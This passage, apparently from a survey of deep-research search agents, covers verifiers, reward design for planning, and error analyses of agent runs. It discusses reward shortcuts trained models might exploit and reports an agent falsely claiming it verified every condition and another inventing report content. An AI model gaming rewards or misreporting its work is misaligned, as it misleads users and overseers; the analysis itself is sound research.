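The last three classes often followed from earlier mistakes. The annotators' lists overlapped by an average of 63%, so the order of the largest classes is more reliable than the exact counts.

DeepVerifier uses this classification as a rubric, a guide to what it should look for.

1. A model summarizes the run step by step, listing each source and what the agent took from it. The full runs averaged 8.2 million tokens, too long for any model to read at once.
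2. The model compares the summary with the rubric and flags suspicious steps, such as taking a researcher's first publication from an incomplete secondary source.
3. It writes up to three follow-up questions, each with a source that could settle it.
4. A separate agent looks up the answers.
5. A judge scores the original answer from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct). A score of 1 or 2 rejects it.

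Wan and colleagues tested the system on 90 answers to GAIA questions, of which 42 were wrong, and compared it with two simpler versions.

| Version | Wrong answers rejected, out of 42 | Right answers rejected, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30 | 10 |
| Agent checks the whole answer, without follow-up questions | 20 | 3 |
| Judge reads the record, without new searches | 6 | 0 |

Without new searches, the judge caught only obvious failures. The agent without follow-up questions tended to solve the whole task again and was prone to repeat the original mistakes. The full system caught the most wrong answers but also rejected more than a fifth of the right ones. It judged 68 answers correctly, compared with 65 for the agent without follow-up questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

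When DeepVerifier rejects an answer, it sends the search agent feedback on what to fix, and the agent tries again. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on the full GAIA set rose from about 52% to a peak of 60% after four rounds and was 59% after ten. On BrowseComp, it rose from 5% to 10% and ended at 9%. On xbench-DeepSearch, it rose from 41% to 47% after two rounds but was back at 41% after the third, so the changes on that benchmark are probably mostly noise.

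The gains level off because later rounds also do harm. After a few rounds, the agent has corrected most of the answers it can, but the verifier keeps rejecting some right answers, which the agent then replaces with wrong ones. Keeping every candidate and returning the highest-scoring one, as FineVerify does, would let the agent recover an answer it had abandoned.

### When the checker shares the searcher's evidence

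Two checks can share errors in the same way as two copies of one source. Suppose each check accepts a wrong answer 20% of the time. Both accept it 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always fail on the same answers. In general, if each check fails with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0.39 gives about 10%. This is the average that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured between nine language models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Kohli converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

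n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous items, since the reference answers came from a majority vote of 100 people who often disagreed. The models also had only the sentences to go on, much like several checkers that all read the same retrieved page.

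*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Using a model from another company as the checker may therefore catch fewer errors than expected.

When checking an answer, new evidence can help more than a new model. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) took 60 questions about company filings and changed one figure in each question's source passage by between 18% and 27%, making it wrong but still plausible. The small model Mistral-7B answered each question five times from the altered passage. Its answers agreed with each other about as often as they did when the passage was correct (59% and 55%), but its accuracy fell from 50% to zero.

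The researchers then compared two ways of checking these answers. The first rejected an answer if its figure was not in the altered passage that the model had read, and caught 35% of the errors. The second rejected an answer if its figure was not in the original passage, and caught 77%. It missed wrong answers that used another figure from the original passage. On 40 questions with DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, the two checks caught 68% and 90% of the errors, respectively.

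The second check was given the correct passage, whereas a real agent would first have to find the original filing, so 77% and 90% are the most that an independent check of this kind could catch. Both models are small, but a larger one would also have trouble noticing a plausible wrong figure without another source to compare it with.

The same problem appeared in Rajpurohit and colleagues' own financial assistant. When they asked how NVIDIA's revenue had changed, it answered with sample figures for AMD, a different chip company. Its validator accepted the answer because the numbers matched the notes the answer was based on, but it didn't check which company the notes were about.

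In systems that write research reports, the reviewing agent often sees the same evidence as the writer, so it can tell whether the report matches that evidence but not whether the evidence is wrong. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common weakness of such systems.

A checker that rereads the searcher's record can catch evidence that the searcher overlooked. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A checker that reads only the searcher's summary would probably miss such evidence too.

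The checker should start with the question and the candidate answer, and find its own source before it looks at the searcher's. For example, if the searcher's snippet says that CITIC has 773 branches, a checker that only rereads the snippet will confirm that figure every time, but one that opens the bank's latest annual report can discover that it is out of date. The checker should also compare the name, date and definition in the source with those in the question, because if it checked only the number, it would accept AMD's revenue as NVIDIA's.

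## Can a model be trained to plan its searches?

Most of the planning described so far comes from instructions in prompts about how to split a question or when to delegate. Developers can also train the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely.

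### Which step earned the reward?

The simplest reward for a lookup is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't show whether the plan, a search or the reading deserves the credit, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same question several times. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, then gets an advantage of

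Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The basic method applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote in an attempt. A pointless search in a correct attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the search that found the answer, and a sound plan becomes less likely if the model later misreads a page and answers wrongly.

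The agent in the bank comparison got full marks despite relying on a figure from 2011, so training on that attempt would reinforce the mistake.

These errors tend to average out over enough attempts, because pointless searches also appear in wrong attempts. But search agents are slow and expensive to train. In *DEEPPLANNER*, Fan, Yao and colleagues (2025) stopped after 48 training steps because of the cost.

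### Rewarding a good split

One remedy is to reward intermediate steps as well as the answer. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelSearch*, add up four terms:

- **Correctness.** The model earns 1 if its answer exactly matches the reference answer.
- **Splitting.** It earns 0.15 for leaving a question whole when the parts depend on each other or there is only one part, and somewhat more for splitting a question that can be split.
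- **Parallel execution.** A question that can be split, or that asks for a single fact, should take exactly one round of searching, and each extra round costs 0.35. A chain should take at least two rounds, and the model loses points for using fewer.
- **Format.** A small adjustment rewards output that the software can read.

To apply these terms, the training program must identify which questions can be split. HotpotQA, one of the two training sets, labels each question as a comparison or a chain.

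The researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, a base version and an "instruct" version already trained to follow instructions. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of questions that can be split. Search-R1 is an earlier agent that searches one step at a time.

| Starting model | Search-R1 | Search-R1 with a prompt to split | ParallelSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 52.2% | 56.0% | 64.9% |
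| Base | 61.1% | 61.6% | 64.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 12.7 points was for the instruct model. The base model gained only 3.4 points. Both ended at about the same accuracy, which means much of the instruct model's gain came from catching up with the base model. Across both models, ParallelSearch took 30% fewer turns but only about 10% less time, probably because searching a stored collection is quick.

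Training didn't make the model worse at questions that can't be split. On three sets of mostly single-fact questions, the base model scored 0.4 and 1.4 points higher than Search-R1 on the first two and 1.4 points lower on the third. On MuSiQue, whose questions link several single-step questions together, the base model scored 22.9% and Search-R1 scored 18.7%.

The penalty for extra rounds mattered more to efficiency than the bonus for splitting. Without the bonus, the instruct model still split 91% of HotpotQA's comparisons and needed 2.2 turns on average. Without the penalty, it split 96% but took 2.7 turns, because it often kept searching afterward. The best weights for the penalty and bonus are uncertain. Accuracy varied irregularly as the weights changed, and the paper reports identical results for two settings, which looks like a copying error.

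SubSearch, the system behind the bank example, needs no labels. Petcu and colleagues turn each question and each retrieved text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate rewards from how similar the embeddings are. A subquestion scores well for answerability, A, if it resembles the top three texts that its search returned. A split scores well, D, if the subquestions together resemble the original question but don't resemble one another. The total reward is

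r = R + β(1 − R) × (A + D) / 2 + F

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, F is a format reward, and β grows when the model has recently been getting few answers right. If the answer is right, the middle term disappears, so the quality of the split counts only in failed attempts. A simpler version that always added the terms together did worse (26.9% against 35.1% on HotpotQA), because it marked down correct attempts whose subquestions were imperfect.

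A 3-billion-parameter base model trained this way averaged 36.7% on seven question sets, compared with 32.2% for the same model trained with a prompt to split but without the extra rewards, and 31.2% for Search-R1. But the instruct version became unstable early in training and averaged 30.3%, below Search-R1's 33.6%. In ParallelSearch, the instruct model gained the most, so it is unclear from the two studies which kind of model benefits.

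Petcu and colleagues also tested each reward by itself. On HotpotQA, where questions have several parts, rewarding only answerability gave 35.6% and rewarding only the split gave 34.5%, compared with 30.5% for rewarding only the right answer. On Natural Questions, which asks mostly for single facts, rewarding only the right answer did best at 44.3%, compared with 42.0% for answerability and 40.9% for the split.

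### Training the planner before the answerer

In *DecomposeR*, Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026) separate planning from the rest of the work so that each can be rewarded separately. Their system writes long reports.

1. A planner draws a dependency graph with three types of node. Search nodes hold queries, aggregate nodes each summarize one part of the topic, and a single answer node combines the summaries.
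2. Software runs the searches.
3. The planner revises the graph in light of the results and picks up to four pages to open.
4. An answerer writes the summaries layer by layer, then the report.

Both roles use the same 8-billion-parameter model with different add-on weights. The model first imitates examples from GPT-5-mini. Reinforcement learning then trains the planner with the reward

R = 0.4C + 0.3Q + 0.3G

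or zero if the graph is invalid. C measures how well the plan covers a list of points that a good report should include, which another model writes in advance. Q measures whether the queries are relevant and different from one another, and G whether the graph has several branches that share evidence. The program computes all of this before the answerer writes anything, so a badly written report can't count against a good plan. The answerer's training comes afterward, with the planner fixed.

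The finished DecomposeR beat WebExplorer-8B, a comparable open model, by 5.1 points on DeepResearch Bench, 8.0 on HealthBench (health questions) and 5.9 on ResearchQA-Mini (questions about research literature). WebExplorer's developers trained it to navigate the web rather than to write reports, so it was fairly easy to beat. On HealthBench, DecomposeR was already 5.1 points ahead after learning to imitate GPT-5-mini, before any reinforcement learning.

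A more informative test had GPT-4.1 carry out plans from four different planners, so that only the plans differed.

| Planner | DeepResearch Bench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 35.4 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Trained together with the answerer | 37.5 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Trained separately | 39.8 | 39.7 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5 with a planning prompt | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.5 |

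This is good evidence that training can improve the plans themselves. It doesn't show that training the planner first helped, because the jointly trained planner also had a cruder reward, based only on the final report.

When Hussain and colleagues removed the reward term G, the full system's score on DeepResearch Bench fell from 41.8 to 34.1, below the 36.3 it had reached by imitation alone. Letting the planner revise its graph after the first searches raised scores by 3.9 to 6.7 points, depending on the test.

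### Giving more weight to uncertain steps

DeepPlanner changes how strongly each part of an attempt responds to the final reward, without adding a reward for the quality of the plan. Fan and colleagues required a 7-billion-parameter model to write a plan before its first search, and found that it was much less certain while planning than during the rest of the attempt. Entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, averaged 0.78 for planning tokens and 0.32 for the others.

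DeepPlanner therefore adds a bonus to the advantage A of each token according to its entropy H:

A′ = A + min(0.1 × H, |A| / 2)

In a successful attempt with A = 1, the bonus raises the advantage to 1.078 for a planning token of average entropy, 1.032 for an average token elsewhere, and 1.3 for a very uncertain token with H = 3. In a failed attempt, the bonus reduces the penalty, and the cap of |A| / 2 stops it from turning the penalty into a reward. DeepPlanner also doubles the advantage of the correct attempt that used the fewest tool calls, provided it needed at least two. This puts more weight on harder questions without encouraging unnecessary searches.

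The full method averaged 67.1% on seven question sets, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap that large, although results also vary from one training run to the next. Most of the gain came from the entropy bonus, which reached 66.5% by itself, while doubling alone reached 64.7%. The previous best system, EvolveSearch, scored 66.6% but trained on about ten times as many questions, with twice as many attempts at each.

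### Teaching a lead agent to delegate

Credit assignment gets harder with subagents, because you can't tell from the final answer alone which of them did their jobs. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a lead agent that learned when to create subagents and what to assign them. Moonshot trained only the lead agent. The subagents were fixed earlier versions of the model, and the training treated their reports as input to the lead agent, like search results.

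The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_task

The last part scores the result. The first part rewards creating subagents, to counter what Moonshot calls "serial collapse", in which the lead agent settles into doing everything itself, one step at a time. On its own, that reward would encourage "spurious parallelism", in which the lead agent starts many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. The middle part therefore rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

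Moonshot also limited the length of each attempt in "critical steps" instead of total steps. Each stage counts the lead agent's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over stages of (lead agent's steps + longest subagent's steps)

Suppose a lead agent has to find the boards of 70 companies, at two steps per company. Ten subagents with seven companies each need 1 + 14 = 15 critical steps. If one subagent gets 28 companies and the other nine share the rest, the count rises to 1 + 56 = 57, even though the total work is the same. Adding idle subagents doesn't change the count. The training tasks included no instruction to work in parallel, but many were too large to finish one step at a time within the limit.

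| Kimi K2.5 | BrowseComp | WideSearch (filling in tables) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60.6% | 72.7% |
| One agent that clears its context when full | 74.9% | – |
| Lead agent with subagents | 78.4% | 79.0% |

Moonshot emphasizes that its team of agents scored 17.8 points higher than a single agent on BrowseComp, but the gap shrinks to 3.5 points when the single agent can clear its context and continue. That difference is barely more than chance would explain, and the team could also take many more steps, up to 100 for each subagent.

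The time savings are more convincing. On WideSearch, the team of agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent, and the advantage grew as the target score rose. Kimi also reports on its website 80% less running time in internal evaluations.

These comparisons set a trained team against a single agent. They don't include the same model leading subagents before this training, so they can't separate the effect of learning to delegate from the effect of having subagents.

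### Earning the reward without planning better

A model learns whatever raises its reward, and with each of these methods that can include shortcuts its designers didn't intend.

| Method | Rewards besides the result | Possible shortcut | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParallelSearch | Correct splitting, few rounds | Stop after one round, however poor the results | Reward for the right answer |
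| SubSearch | Subquestions that match the texts found | Ask about a topic that the collection covers well | No effect once the answer is right |
| DecomposeR | Coverage, varied queries, a well-connected graph | Add unneeded searches and links | Each extra search earns less |
| DeepPlanner | Correct format, including a plan | Write a plan and ignore it | Half the reward depends on the answer |
| Kimi K2.5 | Creating subagents, finishing subtasks | Hand out many trivial subtasks | Both bonuses shrink to zero |

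ParallelSearch's reward weights can score a wrong answer above a right one. A model that answers a comparison question correctly after four rounds of searching, without splitting it, scores 1 for the answer minus 3 × 0.35 for the extra rounds, or −0.05. A model that splits the question, searches once and answers wrongly scores more than 0.15. The same penalty applies to extra rounds used to try a fallback source or check a figure, so the reward discourages steps that a careful lookup needs.

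Penalizing long searches can also teach a model not to search. Zhao and colleagues report this problem with OTC, an earlier method, and avoid it by penalizing attempts with no search.

SubSearch's answerability reward measures whether a text is on topic, not whether it contains the answer. A text about UniCredit's Romanian subsidiary closely resembles a question about UniCredit's branches, so it could score highly even if it gives the wrong number.

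DecomposeR's graph term G favors larger plans even for simple questions. A sensible plan for the bank comparison has two searches feeding one summary, which gives G = 0.30. A plan with four searches and two summaries, where every search feeds both summaries, gets at least 0.55. The other terms may offset this if the extra queries are repetitive or irrelevant. The larger plan may well be better for a long report, but it would mostly waste searches on a lookup of two numbers. The test with GPT-4.1 still suggests that the planner learned something useful.

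*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) takes a more direct approach, giving the model a bonus when the number of calls in a round reaches a threshold. A model could earn the bonus by making unnecessary calls, although a separate reward for efficiency discourages this.

Rewarding only the final answer avoids most of these shortcuts but brings back the credit-assignment problem. Moonshot's compromise is to use the extra rewards to get the model to try parallel work, then phase them out so that whether it continues depends on the results.

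### Practicing on a simulated web

Training takes many searches whatever the reward, and search companies charge for searches and limit their rate. *DR Tulu 2* replaces the live web with a stored collection during training. An agent explores a set of documents and writes questions, each with a way to check the answer. The system then predicts what a model might search for while working on those questions and downloads matching web pages once.

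Training in simulation cut the average time spent waiting for searches from 186 seconds per attempt to 0.8, and the search bill from $4,548 to $17.52. Chen and colleagues found no loss of skill on the live web, where accuracy averaged over three subject areas was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training on the live web and 38.2% after training in simulation.

Adding the downloaded pages worked better than using a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. A weaker search engine also produced a better agent than a strong one, because the model learned to keep trying. A stored collection also makes credit assignment easier, because the same query always returns the same documents. If two attempts end differently, the difference comes from the model's choices.

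The resulting model has only 4 billion parameters. It averaged 49.3 on ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent, and came within a point of Qwen3.5-397B, a general model almost 100 times its size. These gains came from a better training environment, so they show that search skill can be trained, but not how much of that skill is planning.

### Do the gains hold for large models?

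All the trained models described here except Kimi K2.5 have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models probably have less to gain from such training. With only a planning prompt, GPT-5 wrote plans about as good as those of DecomposeR's trained planner, and in ParallelSearch, the model that was stronger before training gained far less. Many commercial models also make parallel calls without special instructions, although their developers may have trained them to do so.

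Small trained models also remain well behind the strongest general models on hard lookups. DR Tulu 2's model scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, while the strongest general models exceed 90%.

The main public evidence on a large model comes from Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial system whose developers had disclosed training a lead agent this way. According to the survey, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

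An outside test suggests that the skill may not transfer well to a different setup. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had ten models lead subagents on 400 tasks. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with fewer. Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth in average accuracy, with 32.8% compared with 50.5% for GPT-5.4. On the tasks drawn from WideSearch, it scored 12.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 38.7%.

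The test differed from Kimi K2.5's training in ways that probably hurt the model's performance. The lead agent couldn't use search tools itself, and its subagents were smaller models from several companies instead of versions of Kimi. But the result shows that a model can learn to start many subagents without learning to divide the work well. Gao and colleagues also found that most models were better at splitting and assigning tasks than at combining the results, and a reward for creating subagents does nothing to improve how a model combines them.

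## Where do search plans go wrong, and can the errors be caught?

A wrong answer shows that a search failed, but not at which step. The agent may have split the question badly, settled on a candidate too early or misread a page at the end. To find out, researchers have to read the trajectories, and several groups did this on a large scale in 2025 and 2026. Others have built systems that look for errors automatically, either in a finished search or while the agent can still change course.

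### Marking the harmful steps

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 questions from BrowseComp, GAIA and xbench, using two agent frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent. They divided each of the 2,790 resulting trajectories into steps, where a step is a stretch of work toward one local goal, such as finding candidates or checking a source.

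Two language models flagged possible errors in the steps, and two experts from a pool of seven checked and corrected the flags. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on this. A step counts as an error if it introduces, relies on or repeats a mistaken, unsupported or premature judgment that affects the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrected don't count.

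| | All runs | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 67.7% | 97.3% | 36.9% |
| Steps that are errors | – | 17.4% | 6.3% |

These figures imply that about half of the runs ended in a wrong answer, and that about 96% of runs without a marked error were right, compared with about 27% of runs with one. The experts could see the reference answer as they worked, which may have led them to look harder for errors in the failed runs, so the true link between errors and failure could be somewhat weaker.

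### Searching is safer than deciding

Most steps were searches, and few of these were errors. Errors were much more likely when the agent chose between candidates or wrote its answer.

| Type of step | Share that were errors |
|---|---|
| Searching and opening pages | 2.9% |
| Deciding on a candidate | 60.5% |
| Writing the final answer | 51.8% |

The definition of an error explains part of this contrast, because it covers decisions based on too little evidence but not searches that find nothing. When a poor search causes a bad decision, for example by returning candidates that don't include the right one, the experts might mark only the decision.

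Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors into 18 types. The most common was the evidence gap, in which the agent treats a claim as established without adequate support. The claim may still be true, and runs with evidence gaps were less likely to fail than runs with several rarer errors: missed checks, wrong candidate sets, anchoring (holding on to an early idea) and misread constraints. A misread constraint, for example, can send the whole search after the wrong thing.

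In one case, the agent worked from a wrong set of candidates. The question asked which fruits in Janet Fish's painting *Embroidery from Uzbekistan* were also on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in 1949. The agent found a partial description of the painting that mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons, and treated these as the complete list of fruits. Later searches suggested that the painting might also include bananas, but the agent concluded that it didn't and that the question was impossible to answer. The correct answer was pears and bananas.

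The type of first error also varied by model. GPT-5's first errors were mostly about evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro's were mostly about constraints, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were more evenly mixed.

### How one search went wrong

In another of the paper's examples, an early guess leads to a wrong answer. The question describes a snooker match by the sizes of both players' breaks (the points a player scores in one visit to the table), the year the loser turned professional, and the month the referee became an international referee. It asks how many points the two players scored in total, and the correct answer is 1,419.

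| Step | What the agent did | Error? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tried several players and events, then took up the 2021 UK Championship final as a likely match | Yes, it hadn't checked the full set of clues |
| 2 | Looked up frame scores and match statistics | No |
| 3 | Called the match a strong candidate and looked up when Zhao Xintong turned professional | Yes, Zhao won the match and the clue is about the loser |
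| 4–6 | Searched for the month in which Ben Williams became an international referee | No |
| 7 | Found no month, but counted Zhao's year, 2016, as meeting the clue about the loser | Yes |
| 8 | Finished with the same match | Yes |

The agent checked clues one at a time, as a good plan requires, but it checked them all against one match. The breaks were the best clue to test, because few matches would fit the whole pattern and the agent was already looking at match statistics in step 2. Instead, it spent three steps on the referee, though even the right month would not have distinguished between the matches Williams refereed.

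An agent can also give a right answer despite an error along the way. In another run, a lead agent had to identify a historian who gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019, then find the title of an essay by that historian. A subagent reported that Alexis Peri had given seven such talks, but the trajectory shows no searches by that subagent, and several of the talks weren't clearly about the siege. The lead agent accepted the report, said it had verified every condition, and gave the correct title. A user who relied on that claim would have been misled.

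### Two other classifications

Research reports fail in somewhat different ways. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, analyzed about 1,000 reports and sorted the failures into 14 categories, a classification they call DEFT. These are the categories most relevant to lookups:

| Category | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Inventing plausible content | 18.95% |
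| Gathering too little outside information | 16.30% |
| Misunderstanding the request | 10.55% |
| Failing to verify information | 8.72% |
| Following a rigid plan | 5.60% |

In the example of rigid planning, Perplexity Deep Research wrote a report on 20 years of research into corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel. The agent planned 13 subgoals and 11 chapters, based on statistics from publication databases. When it found that it couldn't access the databases, it kept the plan and filled the chapters with made-up content. A reader would notice the invented content before the rigid plan that led to it, so the 5.60% figure may understate the harm rigid plans do.

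Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, looked at factual lookups. They ran two models on 403 questions from four test sets, and GPT-5 labeled the main fault in each run. Adding up their counts gives:

| Main fault | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 113 |
| Poor queries | 79 | 67 |
| Overlooking evidence it had retrieved | 50 | 6 |
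| Relying on search snippets | 34 | 38 |
| Stopping too early | 18 | 174 |
| Following an unproductive line for too long | 26 | 5 |

(The MiroThinker column adds up to 405, so a few of the published counts must be slightly off.)

GPT-5-mini's main weakness was stopping too early, while MiroThinker more often kept searching but wrote poor queries or missed evidence it had already retrieved. A rule against stopping early wouldn't improve MiroThinker's queries, and a shorter search limit would hardly affect GPT-5-mini's early stopping.

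Unproductive lines of search were the main fault in only 31 of the 806 runs, or about 4%. The judge's instructions define such a line as three or more steps spent on irrelevant pages, or an endless loop. But if an agent wrote poor queries and also followed a bad lead too long, the run might be counted only under poor queries, so the problem probably affects more than 4% of the runs.

The judge also had access to the right answers. On each test set, the share of MiroThinker's runs without a fault was within three percentage points of its accuracy, so the fault label may mostly reflect whether the answer was right. The pattern doesn't hold for GPT-5-mini on xbench, where 41% of answers were right but only 19% of runs had no fault.

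Yu and colleagues counted technical errors separately, such as passing a web address to a search engine instead of opening the page. These errors predicted success poorly. MiroThinker made a technical error in 72% of its steps on GAIA and answered 63% of the questions correctly, while on BrowseComp it made one in 25% of its steps and answered 17% correctly. GAIA's questions are easier, and agents often recover from a failed call by trying another.

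### Where the classifications agree

| | TELBench study | DEFT | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What received a label | A step in a lookup | A written report | A whole lookup |
| Claims without support | Evidence gaps, the most common fault | Invented or unverified content, 28% of failures | Reliance on snippets, 9% of runs |
| Keeping to a bad line | Anchoring, rarer but more harmful | Rigid planning, 6% of failures | Unproductive lines, 4% of runs |
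| Misreading the question | Misread constraints, rarer but more harmful | Misunderstood requests, 11% of failures | No category |
| Poor searching | Bad queries and wrong candidate sets | Too little outside information, 16% of failures | Poor queries, 18% of runs |
| Stopping too early | No separate category | No separate category | 24% of runs |

(TELBench is the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built from their marked trajectories.)

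All three studies found agents relying on claims they hadn't properly checked and, less often, continuing a line of work after it had stopped making sense. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that failures of planning and memory came to dominate as web, database, operating-system and robot tasks grew longer. The problem is therefore not specific to search.

The studies seem to disagree about searching, largely because they counted different things. Searching was the safest type of step in the TELBench study, but poor queries were one of the two most common faults in Yu and colleagues' study. Yu and colleagues would count a run with twenty useless queries in a row as a failure, while the TELBench experts wouldn't mark any of those queries unless the agent drew a wrong conclusion.

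Finding the right documents is often no longer the main problem for a strong model with good search tools, such as GPT-5.5 using Question's Gambit. Smaller models like MiroThinker-30B still have more to gain from better queries. DeepVerifier's rubric also puts errors in finding sources first, but that category includes reliance on the wrong evidence, which the TELBench study would classify under evidence.

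Most of the models in these studies are from 2025, so the error rates may be out of date. Newer models may still settle for their first attempt, but these studies can't show how often.

### Auditing a finished search

The DRIFT system, which Wang and colleagues introduced with TELBench, looks for errors in a completed trajectory. It checks the claims an agent relied on instead of judging each step separately.

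1. A model reads the trajectory and lists the claims that affected the answer.
2. It rates the support for each claim in the trajectory as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
3. Specialist checkers examine the doubtful claims. One looks at whether the agent had the right person or thing, for example, and another at whether a calculation was correct.
4. The system traces each bad claim through the trajectory and marks the steps that adopted it, built on it or put it in the answer.

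Each claim in the list has six parts:

c = (a, i, b, U, τ, σ)

Here a is the claim, i is the step that introduced it, b is the first step it affected, U is the set of later steps that used it, τ is its type and σ is its status, such as tentative or final. In the snooker search, a would be "the match is the 2021 UK Championship final", and both i and b would be step 1. Nearly every later step used the claim, so step 4 of the audit has to separate the steps that depended on it being true from those that only looked for more information.

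TELBench contains 1,000 trajectories with errors. The table compares DRIFT with the same model reading the whole trajectory once. F1 measures how well the flagged steps match the experts' marks, and the last two columns show how often the system identified the first error.

| Model | F1, single reading | F1, DRIFT | First error, single reading | First error, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
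| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT raised F1 by 17 to 33 points, but it improved detection of first errors by only 4 to 13 points. On the 400 hardest trajectories, it found the first error at most 12% of the time. In the snooker case, most simpler auditors flagged only step 7, where the agent used the winner's year for the loser. DRIFT marked exactly the same four steps as the experts when it ran on Claude or DeepSeek.

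To repair a search, the agent should restart at the first error. If it restarted the snooker search at step 7, it would still be looking at the wrong match. An automatic restart would usually begin in the wrong place, because the first error is correctly identified in less than a quarter of cases.

DRIFT used about three times as many tokens as a single reading with GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek, and nearly five times as many with Gemini. Extra computation doesn't explain all of DRIFT's gain, because auditing with Claude Code, a general coding agent, used more tokens than DRIFT with three of the four models and scored far lower with all four.

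Every trajectory in TELBench contains an error, so the test doesn't show how often DRIFT would flag an error in a sound search. DRIFT also has access only to the trajectory. It can detect that a claim has no support, but an outdated figure that the agent copied accurately from an undated page would appear to be directly supported.

### Keeping a ledger during the search

A list of claims can also guide a search in progress. Chabra, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *Dossier*, describe an agent that keeps a ledger of what it has established and what it still needs. Each claim has a status:

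- **Verified:** one document confirms it.
- **Corroborated:** several independent sources support it.
- **Unverified:** it comes from a secondary source or from context, without a primary source.
- **Contradicted:** evidence refutes it.
- **Hypothesis:** the model inferred it and needs to test it.

In each round, the agent updates the ledger, lists the remaining gaps and writes up to five queries to fill them. The searches run in parallel, and a separate call extracts findings from each set of results. The agent merges these findings into the ledger at the start of the next round, which is when conflicts between them appear. After a set number of rounds, it writes an answer from the ledger.

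One BrowseComp-Plus question describes an actor who had driven a taxi, made his television debut in 2004 and changed schools at least ten times, and whose girlfriend had played volleyball. An agent that searched one step at a time put nearly all of these details into its first query and gave up after 26 steps and 120 documents.

Dossier found the actor Cory Monteith in its first round and verified that he had driven a taxi. One source put his first television credit in 2006, so Dossier marked the clue about a 2004 debut as contradicted in its ledger. It listed the clues about schools and volleyball as gaps. The next round included queries about all three clues, such as whether his girlfriend, Lea Michele, had played volleyball. By the tenth round, the agent had resolved the gaps and given the right answer, which it would have missed if it had dropped Monteith at the first contradiction.

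Chabra and colleagues tested Dossier on 400 BrowseComp-Plus questions. They compared it with a single agent searching one step at a time, and with five such agents working separately. Each method could make at most 100 model calls per question.

| Model | One agent | Five separate agents | Dossier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53.9% | 65.2% | 75.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 39.0% | 44.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

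The scoring favored the five separate agents, because it counted a question as solved if any of them was right. With GPT-5-mini, those agents retrieved more of the relevant documents than Dossier (84% against 76%) but answered fewer questions correctly. In one case, all five agents chose the Vasco da Gama Pillar in Kenya when the answer was Magellan's Cross in the Philippines. Both monuments are linked to Portuguese navigators. The agents reached the same wrong answer by different paths, so a vote among them would not have caught the error.

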